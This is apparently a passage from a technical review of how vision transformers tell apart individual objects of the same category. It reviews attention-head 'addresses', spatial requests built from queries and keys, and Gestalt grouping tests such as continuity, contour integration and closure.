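| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.779 | 0.746 |
| SigLIP | 0.550 | 0.581 | 0.737 | 0.702 |
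| Supervised classifier | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.648 | 0.625 |

(Registers are extra tokens that belong to no patch, and SigLIP is a relative of CLIP.)

Routing scores higher than whole tokens in every network, but the size of the advantage varies a lot. It is about 0.2 in DINOv3 and about 0.05 in the original DINO and the supervised classifier, and no head in the classifier stands out. MAE has the highest score on VOC, which is surprising because same-object probes detected almost nothing in its tokens. The probe in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, for instance, reached only 0.54 on MAE. A weak probe result at one layer therefore doesn't rule out that the network distinguishes individual objects elsewhere.

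Values, however, were best for telling whether two different objects belonged to the same category. The researchers tested this at the same heads, using pairs of patches on different objects, again matched for displacement. Only 47 photographs had suitable pairs, but the result agrees with earlier work. *Objects as Addresses* summarizes *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways from Spectral Clustering* (2023) as finding that queries and keys hold strong spatial structure, while values hold more information about meaning.

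Queries, keys and values can differ in this way because a head computes them from the same token with different matrices. Suppose a token has two entries, one for "zebra" and one that differs between the two animals. Patches on zebra A have the token (10, 1), and patches on zebra B have (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the two animals is 0.98, barely below the 1 between two patches on the same animal. A query matrix that divides the first entry by 10 and triples the second turns the tokens into (1, 3) and (1, −3), which lowers their cosine similarity to −0.8. A value matrix that keeps only the first entry gives the two animals identical values.

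In a real ViT-Base head, each matrix reduces 768 numbers to 64 and can discard different information. The head amplifies a distinction between the zebras that is already in the token but too faint for cosine similarity to pick up. This separation also makes sense for training, because a network can use a signal about individuals to control where a patch draws information from without copying that signal into other tokens.

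DINOv3 is a partial exception to this account because it uses rotary position encoding. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this encoding rotates queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. It does not rotate the values. The Montréal researchers measured queries and keys after this rotation, so in DINOv3 these have positional information that the values lack by design. Displacement matching limits how much this helps, but DINOv2 gives a cleaner comparison because it adds position only once, at the input.

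Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *CoViT*, take the opposing view that vision transformers inherently can't distinguish objects of the same category and represent two dogs in roughly the same way. This is fair for whole tokens, whose AUC of 0.55 to 0.63 isn't far above chance, but it ignores what happens inside the attention heads. Yet their remedy thresholds a network's attention maps, treats each connected region as one object, and trains the network further to pull together the representations of patches within a region and push away those of similar patches outside it. For DINO, this raised the instance segmentation score on COCO by 3.2%. The attention maps must have contained some useful information about individual objects, although splitting them into connected regions would separate two dogs that stand apart even if the attention covered both equally.

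### Object information in queries, keys and values

Rawlekar and colleagues found that values ranked ahead of queries, which seems to contradict the Montréal results. For every head in every layer, they made one similarity map from the queries, one from the keys and one from the values, and averaged them. They sorted the heads into five clusters by these averaged maps and kept the cluster with the most heads from the final layer. Then they gave the selected heads to TokenCut, a method that divides patches into object and background and draws a box around the object. TokenCut had previously used only the final layer's keys.

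Rawlekar and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with a real object's box was more than half of the two boxes' combined area. On one set of VOC photographs, the share of correct boxes rose from 26.0% to 30.8% for DINOv3 and from 16.2% to 25.7% for DINOv2. When they selected heads only from DINOv3's final layer, the share was 27.5%, so most of the improvement came from earlier layers. They also tried selecting heads with one kind of vector at a time. Keys worked better than values, and values better than queries, but the average of all three worked best.

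The rankings differ because the papers test different tasks. Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates only foreground from background, which a head can do well even if it merges two zebras into one object. *Objects as Addresses* also included a foreground test, in which the routing side and the values scored about equally on average. Rawlekar and colleagues' finding that heads sensitive to objects are most common in the final layer is partly circular, because they chose their cluster by counting final-layer heads. The improvement in the boxes doesn't depend on that count, so it is better evidence that object information is spread across layers.

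### Where the patches of one object draw information from

The Montréal researchers examined where a head that separates individuals directs its attention. Two patches on one zebra might attend to each other, or both might attend to the same other places. They measured the second possibility by the overlap between the patches' full attention patterns, $\sum_k \sqrt{A_{ik} A_{jk}}$, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. In DINOv2, this overlap had an AUC of 0.873 on VOC, compared with 0.795 for direct attention. Overlap did better than direct attention in 14 of 16 combinations of network and dataset, and both exceptions involved SigLIP.

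The researchers then reduced each pattern to a single location, which they call the attention address. It is the average position of the patches that patch $i$ attends to, weighted by attention:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$ and the weights over image patches add up to one. If a patch puts half its attention on row 4, column 3, another 0.3 on row 4, column 5, and 0.2 on row 6, column 3, its address is row 4.4, column 3.6. The address needn't be the centre of the object or even a place that receives much attention, because it averages over everything. Still, these two numbers separated individuals almost as well as the full pattern of 196 weights, with an AUC of 0.870.

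The address depends on what is in the current picture, so attention's tendency to stay close does not by itself explain why nearby patches share one. When the researchers replaced the real attention with weights that depended only on distance and spread equally far on average, the AUC fell to 0.518. It was 0.523 when they used the head's attention from a different photograph.

Appearance doesn't explain the result either. In 215 COCO scenes with several people, the researchers paired different body parts, such as a head and a torso. Same-object pairs came from one person, and cross-object pairs used the same two parts from different people at the same displacement. The address separated the people with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.856 for query similarity, 0.720 for value similarity and 0.651 for token similarity. This is probably the study's most convincing result, because a head and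 a torso look very different, and category and distance can explain little of the separation.

To test the opposite case, two objects that look exactly alike, the researchers pasted two copies of a zebra onto a background. In all nine combinations of three zebras and three backgrounds, the copies had separate addresses in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.68 patches on average, while the other copy's address moved by 0.98. However, a head in which every patch attended to its own surroundings would also give the copies separate addresses that moved with them. The zebra test shows that appearance doesn't determine the address, but showing that grouping is involved requires the distance control and the body parts.

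### How a query selects a region

Patches that look different can share an address if their queries favour the same region of the image. For that to work, the keys have to contain information about where they are. The researchers averaged the keys at each grid position over the 102 development photographs, so that most of the content cancelled out, and fitted the result with a quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$:

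$$\bar{k}(r,c) \approx b_0 + b_1 r + b_2 c + b_3 r^2 + b_4 c^2 + b_5 rc$$

Each $b$ is a vector of 64 numbers, like the keys. For the selected DINOv2 head, this function captured 91% of the variation in the average keys across positions, and a linear function captured 67%.

Attention depends on the product of a query with each key. Multiplying a query $q_i$ by the fitted function gives a score for every location:

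$$F_i(r,c) = \theta_{i1}\, r + \theta_{i2}\, c + \theta_{i3}\, r^2 + \theta_{i4}\, c^2 + \theta_{i5}\, rc$$

Each coefficient $\theta_{ik}$ is $q_i^\top b_k$, for $k = 1$ to $5$. The term with $b_0$ drops out because it adds the same amount everywhere, which does not change the softmax output. The researchers call the five coefficients the spatial request of patch $i$, written $\theta_i = B q_i$, where the rows of $B$ are $b_1$ to $b_5$.

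The squared terms allow a query to favour the middle of an image. Without them, the highest score would always be at an edge. For the columns alone, $F = 16c - 8c^2$. Attention divides scores by 8, the square root of 64, which gives $2c - c^2 = 1 - (c-1)^2$. After softmax, the weights form a bell curve around $c = 1$. The researchers measure $c$ from the centre of the image in standard deviations, so the peak is about four columns to the right of centre. Changing 16 to −16 moves the peak to the same distance left of centre.

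Applying softmax to $F_i$ over the whole grid and averaging the positions with those weights gives the patch's requested destination. This is where its attention would fall if keys contained only this spatial pattern. In DINOv2, the requested destination explained 62% of the variation in the real addresses. The rest comes mainly from image content in the keys, which the fitted function leaves out. On the COCO pairs, the requested destination had an AUC of 0.823, compared with 0.738 for the attention weights that the researchers used to select the head.

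Several controls rule out simpler explanations for this score on VOC. Requests taken from the same grid positions in another photograph gave 0.530, so absolute position contributes little. An untrained network gave 0.517. Category could also affect the score, because a photograph of one giraffe and two zebras has same-object pairs for the giraffe but no cross-object giraffe pairs. When the researchers balanced the categories too, the AUC was still 0.881.

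The quadratic form matters less for telling individuals apart than for predicting attention. The two linear coefficients alone reached 0.871 on VOC, compared with 0.872 for the full request, but adding the squared and mixed terms reduced the average error in the predicted address from 2.11 patches to 1.90. Many other DINOv2 heads have keys that fit the quadratic function well but hardly separate individuals. Spatial keys let a network select regions, but they don't ensure that the queries on one object select the same region.

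### Swapping requests between people

If the request controls attention, changing the request should move attention. In each of the 215 scenes, the researchers changed the query of a patch on person A so that its request matched that of a patch on person B. They used the smallest change that achieves this, $\Delta q = B^{+}(\theta_B - \theta_A)$, where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix $B$. As a control, they changed the query by the same amount in random directions that left the request unchanged.

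They scored each result by the attention on B minus the attention on A, which runs from −1 to +1. The score was −0.50 before the edit, +0.22 after the swap and −0.49 after the control edit. The address moved 3.68 patches on average, close to the predicted 3.81. Smaller edits had smaller effects, with a score of −0.21 at half size and +0.03 at three quarters. A request from a very different patch on person A left most of the attention on A, with a score of −0.41.

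The change did not persist through the network. A head in layer 11 that also separates individuals went from −0.36 to −0.25, and one in layer 12 went from −0.28 to −0.24. Both still favoured person A. The edit changed one query in one head, so later layers still had plenty of unedited information about the patch. The experiment shows control over only a single head's attention.

The same swap reversed the preference in six of the other seven ViT-Base networks and in DINOv2-Large. Two networks differed from the pattern in some way.

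- In SigLIP the preference reversed, from −0.20 to +0.13, but the requested destination didn't predict where the attention went. The selected head puts about a third of each patch's attention on one single patch, whatever the image shows. Once the researchers left out the two most attended patches, the requested destination explained 65% of the movement.
- In the supervised classifier the score only moved from −0.15 to −0.06. The selection procedure had picked an unusual head, which it chose in just 8% of random re-splits. At the head it chose most often, the swap did reverse the preference, from −0.37 to +0.10.

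Both repairs came after the failures, so they are weaker evidence than the original predictions. The second also supports only part of the claim. At the more typical head of the supervised classifier, the request separated body parts of different people with an AUC of only 0.593, compared with 0.680 for the best ordinary similarity measure. The original DINO shows that a network can reliably steer attention by location without giving each person a separate location. Its requests predict attention better than DINOv2's do, explaining 84% of the variation in addresses, but they separate people with an AUC of only 0.634.

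### Sorting whole photographs into objects

The pair tests require someone to mark which patches lie on objects. As a more practical test, the researchers clustered all the patches of a photograph by their requests, using mean-shift, which doesn't need to be given the number of objects. They chose its one setting on labelled VOC photographs, then ran it on 1,587 COCO photographs, each with at least two objects of the same category.

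They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which checks, for every pair of object patches, whether the clusters and the true labels agree about whether the two belong together. Random clusters average 0, and perfect ones score 1. They also scored the masks by how well each cluster matched an object's full outline.

| Clustering based on | Adjusted Rand index | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|
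| Spatial requests | 0.615 | 0.429 |
| Full attention patterns | 0.649 | 0.403 |
| Final-layer tokens | 0.289 | 0.317 |
| Final-layer tokens and patch coordinates | 0.403 | 0.375 |
| Patch coordinates only | 0.325 | 0.229 |
| SPOT | 0.356 | 0.288 |

SPOT is a model that other researchers trained on COCO, without labels, to divide images into objects. It builds on the original DINO, so it is fairer to compare it with requests from that network, which score 0.398. On all 5,000 validation photographs, where repeated objects are usually less of a problem, SPOT produced better masks, but requests were still better at keeping objects apart.

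Adding coordinates to the tokens helped, but they still scored far below the requests, so position alone doesn't explain why the requests did better. A comparison with tokens from a middle layer would have been useful, since Li and colleagues found that similar objects merge towards the end of the network. The method failed for the supervised classifier, where requests scored 0.233 and tokens 0.252. It also can't find objects by itself. The index excludes background patches, but in a real photograph these form clusters too, and some of the clusters spill across an object's edge.

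### An individual or a location?

These results could mean that the network represents individual zebras, or that it has learned to use location in a way that happens to separate them. Location is certainly necessary, because only position can distinguish a pasted zebra from its copy, as with Li and colleagues' identical cars. Position matters in real photographs too. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) found that without positional information, a transformer's tokens from different places become nearly interchangeable, in that a single linear layer can reconstruct one from another at any offset.

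But the patch's own location can't be the whole explanation. Two patches on the same zebra tend to have similar addresses, while two patches separated by the same displacement but on different zebras don't. The network must therefore have used the image to group patches by object before or while it computed the queries. The address is a location, and it is informative because all of an object's patches share it.

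That grouping could still be crude. Displacement matching controls for how far apart two patches are, but not for what lies between them. Patches on two different zebras are often separated by a gap or an outline, while patches on the same zebra usually are not. A head could therefore pass most of these tests by sending every patch to the middle of the unbroken striped region around it. Tartaglini and Lepori did find heads that follow continuous contours, mostly in early layers. The researchers show a few examples of touching animals with distinct requests, but they note that the head may not separate every such pair. A better test would use a zebra standing behind a tree, with its head and hindquarters visible on opposite sides, and a second zebra touching it.

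The swap experiment can't settle the question because it doesn't separate person B from B's location. The request depends only on position, so pasting B's request into the same scene with B removed would presumably send attention to the spot where B was.

One finding suggests that the addresses depend little on category. On the same DINOv2 head, the AUC of the address was 0.867 when cross-object pairs came from the same category and 0.850 when they came from different ones. The trained probe in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, however, merges objects of the same category more often than objects of different categories. On COCO, its accuracy on same-category objects was 10.5 points lower after matching for size, and the gap was 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

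Models that answer questions about images also appear to use location to tell individual objects apart. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that they track objects with "position IDs", and *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they attach a code for location to the word for each object. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the main signal for the order of objects comes from the vision network, not the language model. The position IDs become less accurate when several objects share features, as two zebras do.

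The most defensible reading is that the network uses an object's location as a temporary label for it. This label is enough to distinguish two zebras in one picture, but not to recognise the same zebra in the next picture if it has moved. Peters and Kriegeskorte required an object representation to persist when the object moves or disappears, which these experiments don't test because they used still images.

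### Why studies disagree about depth

Published results seem to disagree about which layers have object-level structure. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, this structure increases up to the last layer, while Li and colleagues find that the representations of identical cars separate in the middle layers and merge later. *Objects as Addresses* finds that the representations of identical zebras are still separate in layer 10 of 12. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a cross-object pair, and some from which vectors it compares.

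| Measure | Cross-object pairs | Vectors compared | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity maps, DINOv3 | One object with everything outside it, including background | Whole tokens | Rises to the last layer |
| Trained probe, DINOv2-Large | Mostly different categories or background | Weighted tokens | Peaks at layer 18 of 24 |
| Same probe, red-car images | Two identical cars | Weighted tokens | Cars separate in the middle and merge later |
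| Attention, DINOv2 | Two objects of one category, matched for displacement | Queries, keys and attention weights | Strongest heads in the last layers |

When a test mixes several kinds of cross-object pair, its AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by how common each is. Suppose 90% of the pairs match a dog with the background and 10% match it with another dog. A middle layer with an AUC of 0.80 against the background and 0.70 against the other dog scores 0.79 overall. A late layer with 0.95 against the background but only 0.55 against the other dog scores 0.91, even though it is much worse at telling the dogs apart. An affinity map can therefore improve with depth while the tokens increasingly merge objects of the same kind.

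The red cars and the pasted zebras both involve identical objects, so the choice of pairs can't explain why the cars merge late and the zebras don't. Here the difference probably lies in the vectors. Late tokens contain a lot of category information, and a probe trained on ordinary photographs learns to rely on it. A head's query and key matrices can filter out that information and extract the faint signal that remains. Li and colleagues found that a patch's coordinates became harder, though not necessarily impossible, to decode around layer 21 of DINOv2-Large. The requests of the selected head in layer 22 of that network still separated people with an AUC of 0.955.

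Rotary networks have another way to distinguish individual objects in late layers. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six of 12 layers but kept them in the last six, the networks recovered 50 to 71% of their normal spatial structure by the last layer. So a late head in DINOv3 can get positional information from its own rotations even if earlier layers have discarded it.

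*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the others. The probe was less accurate on pairs of objects from the same category than on pairs from different categories. This gap was largest halfway through DINOv2, at 13.5 points, and only 4.0 points at the output, where the red cars merge. The gap could shrink because the probe gets better at separating two dogs or because it gets worse at separating a dog from a sofa. Only the accuracy on same-category pairs at each layer would show which happened.

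## Which visual cues lead a network to group patches together?

An attention head that separates two zebras must use visual cues to determine which patches belong to each animal. Gestalt psychologists studied the same problem in people about a century ago, and researchers now adapt their displays for networks. Four Gestalt cues matter most here.

| Cue | Display | What people tend to see |
|---|---|---|
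| Nearness | ●● ●● ●● | Three pairs |
| Similarity | ●●○○●● | Three pairs, although the spacing is even |
| Continuity | Two curved rows of dots that cross | Two smooth lines, not two bent lines that touch at a corner |
| Closure | `( )( )( )` | Three closed shapes, although the nearest brackets belong to different shapes |

Photographs can't separate these cues because the cues usually agree. The front dog's patches lie close together and share a colour, and one continuous, closed outline surrounds them. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* cites many measurements showing that natural images are consistent with nearness, continuity and similarity. A network could therefore group patches well in photographs using any one cue. Displacement matching removes nearness, and comparing a head with a torso removes much of the similarity, but two patches on one person still lie within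 one outline.

Artificial displays let an experimenter change one cue and hold the others fixed. But a network trained on photographs has had little training on such images, so it may score low only because they are unfamiliar.

### Early tests with dots and rows of shapes

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argued that transformers group by similarity because of how attention works. They treated the product of a query and a key as a measure of similarity, so each layer should make similar patches more alike. They tested this with 1,800 images of four rows of shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, orientation or size. For each channel of the attention output (one of its 768 numbers in ViT-Base), they averaged the values over the shapes in each group and computed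 a grouping index:

$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

In a supervised ViT-Base, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The index uses no trained readout, but it doesn't establish grouping. A channel that gives 0.9 for red shapes and 0.3 for blue ones has an index of 0.5, even though it only detects red. The index also can't fall below zero, and Mehrani and Tsotsos didn't compare it with an untrained network.

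Later work also narrowed the general claim about attention. Pan, Philip and colleagues, in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, analysed the matrices that produce queries and keys. In many transformers, especially those trained to classify, early layers attended more to similar tokens, but late layers increasingly attended to dissimilar ones.

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a stricter design from the psychologist James Pomerantz. People see four panels and pick the odd one out. In the basic version, each panel holds one dot, which is in a different place in the odd panel. The experimenter then adds a second dot at the same place in all four panels. The new dot alone doesn't help identify the odd panel, but it may be near the first dot in one panel and far from it in the others. People responded 0.38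 seconds faster when the extra dot created a difference in nearness, 0.36 seconds faster when extra dots created a straight line in some panels, and 0.22 seconds faster when they created a difference in orientation.

For the networks, Biscione and Bowers replaced reaction time with the distance $D$ between the activity that two images produce in a layer:

$$CE = \frac{D_{\text{with context}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with context}} + D_{\text{without}}}$$

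A positive value means that the added dots made the two images easier to tell apart, as they do for people. Sixteen networks were tested on 500 randomly generated sets of dots. In the output layer, all the supervised convolutional networks had positive values for nearness and straight lines, and half did for orientation. Supervised transformers were consistently sensitive only to nearness, and two DINO models had negative values for all three. In the middle layers of nearly every network, the added dots made the images harder to tell apart.

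Results with line drawings were weaker still. Only three of the 16 networks had positive values for all five sets of drawings that had helped people most. Replacing a familiar triangle with an unfamiliar shape made little difference, so the networks that succeeded were not just recognising triangles. Biscione and Bowers concluded that networks acquire some grouping effects, but only at the last stage, whereas human vision is thought to group first and recognise afterwards.

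The result depended on the measure, however. Biscione and Bowers used Euclidean distance, and with cosine similarity the effects shrank or reversed. For example, suppose the two single-dot images produce the activity (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the extra dot adds 3 to the last entry of both. The Euclidean distance stays at 1.41, so the effect is zero. But the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9, which counts as a large negative effect even though the dots haven't interacted. Cosine similarity between whole images is therefore biased against finding grouping in this design.

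A larger limitation is that the measure compares two whole images, so it can't show whether a network relates the patches within one image. Later studies looked at those relations directly and found that early layers were sensitive to continuity, including those in the supervised ViT-Base design that Biscione and Bowers had tested.

### Two identical blobs, whole and scrambled

Tartaglini and Lepori built displays in which similarity can't separate the objects. Each image held two copies of one random blob, filled with the same colour and placed 5 to 12 pixels apart on a plain background. For each layer of seven transformers, they trained a separate same-object probe on pairs of patches from whole blobs. They then tested the probes on new whole blobs and on blobs scrambled in one of two ways. They either rotated every patch on the blobs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or shuffled each blob's patches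 among the positions it occupied. Both kinds of scrambling keep the pixels and the occupied positions but break up the outline. A second set of displays used thin open curves instead of blobs.

The table gives the probe's accuracy at its best layer. For the scrambled images, the table uses whichever kind of scrambling gave the higher accuracy, so the differences between whole and scrambled images are conservative. Always choosing the more common answer would give 50.1% accuracy.

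| Network | Blobs, whole | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, whole | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised, 32-pixel patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
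| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

An intact outline raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 points for curves. The distance between patches could explain much of the accuracy that remained after the scrambling. If two blobs were side-by-side blocks of 4 × 4 patches, there would be 240 same-object pairs and 256 cross-object pairs. Classifying pairs by distance alone, with patches at most 3.2 patches apart labeled "same", would be right for 402 of the 496 pairs, or 81%. Tartaglini and Lepori placed the blobs close together to weaken this shortcut, but they don't report how accurate distance alone would be.

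The gain for whole blobs is harder to assign to a single cue. Breaking the outline removes closure as well as continuity, and shuffling also moves pieces of edge into the middle of the blob. The probe was also trained only on whole blobs, so some of the drop could come from testing it on a new kind of image. A second probe, trained on scrambled blobs, would show how much. If it reached 99% on MAE's scrambled images, the tokens would separate the two blobs just as well without a continuous outline, and the first probe would have learned a formula that doesn't fit scrambled images.

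### Attention heads that follow an outline

Tartaglini and Lepori's second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use a probe. They took images of a single blob and chose one patch on its edge. They slid the contents of that patch step by step, so that its piece of outline joined the neighbouring pieces at step $t = 0$ and missed them by more and more on either side. At each step they recorded $a(t)$, the largest attention weight from the neighbouring edge patches to the chosen patch. As a control, they repeated this with the chosen patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps the pixels but breaks the outline. The continuity index of a head is the ratio of the two, with a floor of 1:

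$$S(t) = \max\left(1,\ \frac{a_{\text{original}}(t)}{a_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right)$$

An index of 8 means that the neighbours attend to the patch eight times as strongly when it completes the curve. All seven networks had heads with a high index, mostly in the first four layers. In these heads, the index peaked when the outline lined up and fell as the patch slid away. A head that only matched edge orientation would also attend more to the original patch than to the rotated one, but it would not show the same peak, because sliding the patch doesn't change the orientation of its edge.

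The same heads tended to score highly on other images. The indices of a network's 144 heads had an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets of blobs, curves and photographed objects from ImageNet. Two untrained networks had an index of 1 in every layer except the first, so training produced the continuity heads in later layers. A high index in the first layer, however, may reflect little more than the pixels.

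The index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much attention is involved. Weights of 0.4 and 0.05 give an index of 8, and so do weights of 0.008 and 0.001. Tartaglini and Lepori tested whether the heads matter for grouping by removing them. For each layer, they replaced the outputs of the five heads with the highest index in the preceding layers with an average output, then tested the probe again. They defined selectivity as the loss of accuracy on whole objects minus the loss on scrambled ones. If the five heads contribute by following outlines, removing them should reduce accuracy more when there is an outline to follow.

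That is what happened at the most selective layer of each network. Tartaglini and Lepori also removed 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the original five. They report that removing the continuity heads was typically more selective than removing random ones for at least one layer per network. This is a weak test, because they plot the middle half of the random results, and a set of heads with no special role would land above that range a quarter of the time. Across 11 independent layers, it would do so at least once 96% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{11}$). Layers of one network aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but the best layer still needs to be compared with the best layer of each random set. However, some random sets probably included continuity heads, which would hide a real difference. Tartaglini and Lepori call the result positive but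 "somewhat preliminary".

The existence of heads sensitive to continuity is therefore well supported, and their contribution to grouping is plausible but not yet established.

### Recognising an object from pieces of its outline

The continuity heads connect neighbouring patches. People can also link pieces of an outline across gaps, which psychologists call contour integration. In a standard test, the "snake in the grass" task, people look for a hidden path of small striped elements among many others at random angles. *Grouping in object recognition* explains that people are more likely to detect the path when its elements continue one another smoothly. It also notes that detecting a path is not the same as recognising an object.

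In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested recognition using pictures of everyday objects from 12 categories, such as banana, boot and lamp. They replaced each object's outline with separate fragments. One version used short line segments that followed the outline, and the other used dots, which have no direction. At nine levels of difficulty, the pictures contained from 12% to 100% of the fragments that would fit without overlapping. Fifty people, half for each version, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

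Lonnqvist and colleagues scored the networks on their task answers, which they obtained in two ways. When a network already named ImageNet categories, they translated its answer into one of the task's 12 categories. They also trained a linear decoder on the second-to-last layer, using 120 labelled fragment images at each level. The formulas they fitted to the accuracies of people and of 528 pretrained networks give roughly these values.

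| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a trained decoder | Networks' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

People gain much more from additional fragments than the networks do. With all the fragments present, using a decoder nearly triples the networks' accuracy, which means that much of their failure without it comes from a classifier that was never trained on such images. But even with a decoder, the average network remains far less accurate than people.

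Lonnqvist and colleagues subtracted accuracy on dots from accuracy on line segments to isolate contour integration. People were more accurate with segments, and so were the networks on average, but by a smaller margin. Among 1,038 networks, including 514 that the team trained, this difference correlated with training dataset size at 0.59. Overall accuracy correlated with dataset size at 0.81, and architecture mattered much less. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers in text, came close to human accuracy without a decoder.

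Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that following a contour requires neighbouring units that exchange signals repeatedly. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude from these results that networks can learn contour integration without such connections, given enough data. The difference between segments and dots is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a segment also shows the local direction of the outline. A readout could learn that bananas produce many segments at similar angles and bowls produce a spread of angles, without linking any segment to the next. A third version, with every segment in its original place but turned to a random angle, would separate the two explanations. If networks did much worse on it than on dots, the misaligned segments would be disrupting a process that depends on alignment.

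Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on both fragments and ordinary photographs. These networks developed an advantage for segments and relied more on shape than on texture, but they recognised colour pictures slightly less well. The experiment shows that such training can produce the effect, which the correlations alone could not establish.

### Closure without a complete outline

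The Kanizsa triangle is a famous test of closure. Three black discs, each with a wedge missing, are arranged so that people see a bright triangle whose sides are mostly absent. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, showed this display to a transformer trained with MAE and examined the activity of selected attention heads. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activity varies most, and displayed three of these directions as colours. The area of the triangle stood out from its surroundings only when the discs lined up.

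The paper reports similar maps for two other cues. Along a dotted curve, the blank patches between dots had much the same activity as the patches with dots. When squares formed two clusters, each cluster had its own colour in the map. The blank patches on the curve contain no dot and resemble the background, so their activity must depend on the dots around them. However, an attention head that blurs information over nearby patches would produce a similar map.

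This evidence comes from the network's activity, without a trained readout or labels. But it consists of a few pictures from chosen heads. There is no count of how many heads or displays behave this way, and no comparison with an untrained network. Li, Wen and colleagues also found that a convolutional network trained with MAE separated objects from background much as the transformer did, which suggests that this ability doesn't require attention.

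In a quantitative test, each trial contained one intact photograph and two artificial versions that kept its textures but scrambled its layout. The network's choice was the image whose final-layer features had the greatest average cosine distance from the other two, an untrained similarity measure. Thirty-two people did 16,800 trials of the same task, seeing the images for 800 milliseconds. Most supervised classifiers did worse than people, while networks trained with MAE or CLIP did better. Fine-tuning for classification lowered the scores. In one fine-tuned convolutional network, keeping only the strongest 20% of activations raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6.

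Li, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't test the Gestalt cues directly, only whether a network is sensitive to the arrangement of distant parts. It may not show even that. The artificial versions start as random noise, which a program adjusts over just 10 steps because 100 would take too long, and any leftover noise would distinguish them from real photographs. Early layers of supervised transformers score nearly 100%, as one would expect if a simple difference in texture were enough to tell the images apart.

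### Similarity and closure in 45 models

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with published human data on similarity and closure. Fifteen were vision networks, and 30 were larger models that give text answers to questions about images. Two tasks tested similarity by having the models pick the odd one out of three coloured marks (120 trials) or three photographed objects (500 trials). A third tested closure by having them name the object in each of 80 filled black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. In the fourth, they counted the colours in a scatterplot.

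To get answers from the vision networks, Athreya and Malladi compared image representations by cosine similarity for the odd-one-out tasks and used a simple probe for silhouettes. The probe assigned each image to the category with the nearest average representation. The larger models answered in words.

On coloured marks, DINOv2 matched people's choices 70% of the time and MAE 64%, compared with 35% for always picking the same position. On photographed objects, CLIP did best of the vision networks at 50%, compared with 39% for always picking the same position. These scores show which colours and objects a network represents similarly, but not whether it groups similar things within a display. The network received each mark or object as a separate image, so patches on different marks or objects couldn't exchange information.

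Silhouettes allow a finer comparison, because ten people's answers to each image are public. People named 71.9% correctly, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Athreya and Malladi also measured error consistency, which checks whether a model fails on the same images as people do:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. DINOv2 was right on 80% of the silhouettes and people on 71.9%, so with unrelated errors they would agree on $0.8 \times 0.719 + 0.2 \times 0.281$, or 63% of the images. They agreed on about 79%, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.44. A supervised convolutional network, ConvNeXt-S, had the same accuracy as DINOv2 but a $\kappa$ of 0.37.

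The average $\kappa$ between two people is 0.489. Only four models reached that level, all large commercial models that answer in text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.589. Among the vision networks, CLIP came closest at 0.453, while the more accurate SigLIP reached 0.365. High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has difficulty with the same shapes as people.

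The silhouettes probably do not test closure. A filled silhouette has a complete outline, so the network has no gap to fill and must instead recognise a shape without texture or internal detail. This helps to explain why MAE produced the Kanizsa triangle in Li, Wen and colleagues' maps but named only 39% of the silhouettes correctly. The maps show activity in selected heads, whereas the silhouette score depends on whether a simple readout can identify the category from a representation of the whole image. MAE features are known to need further training before a simple readout can do this well.

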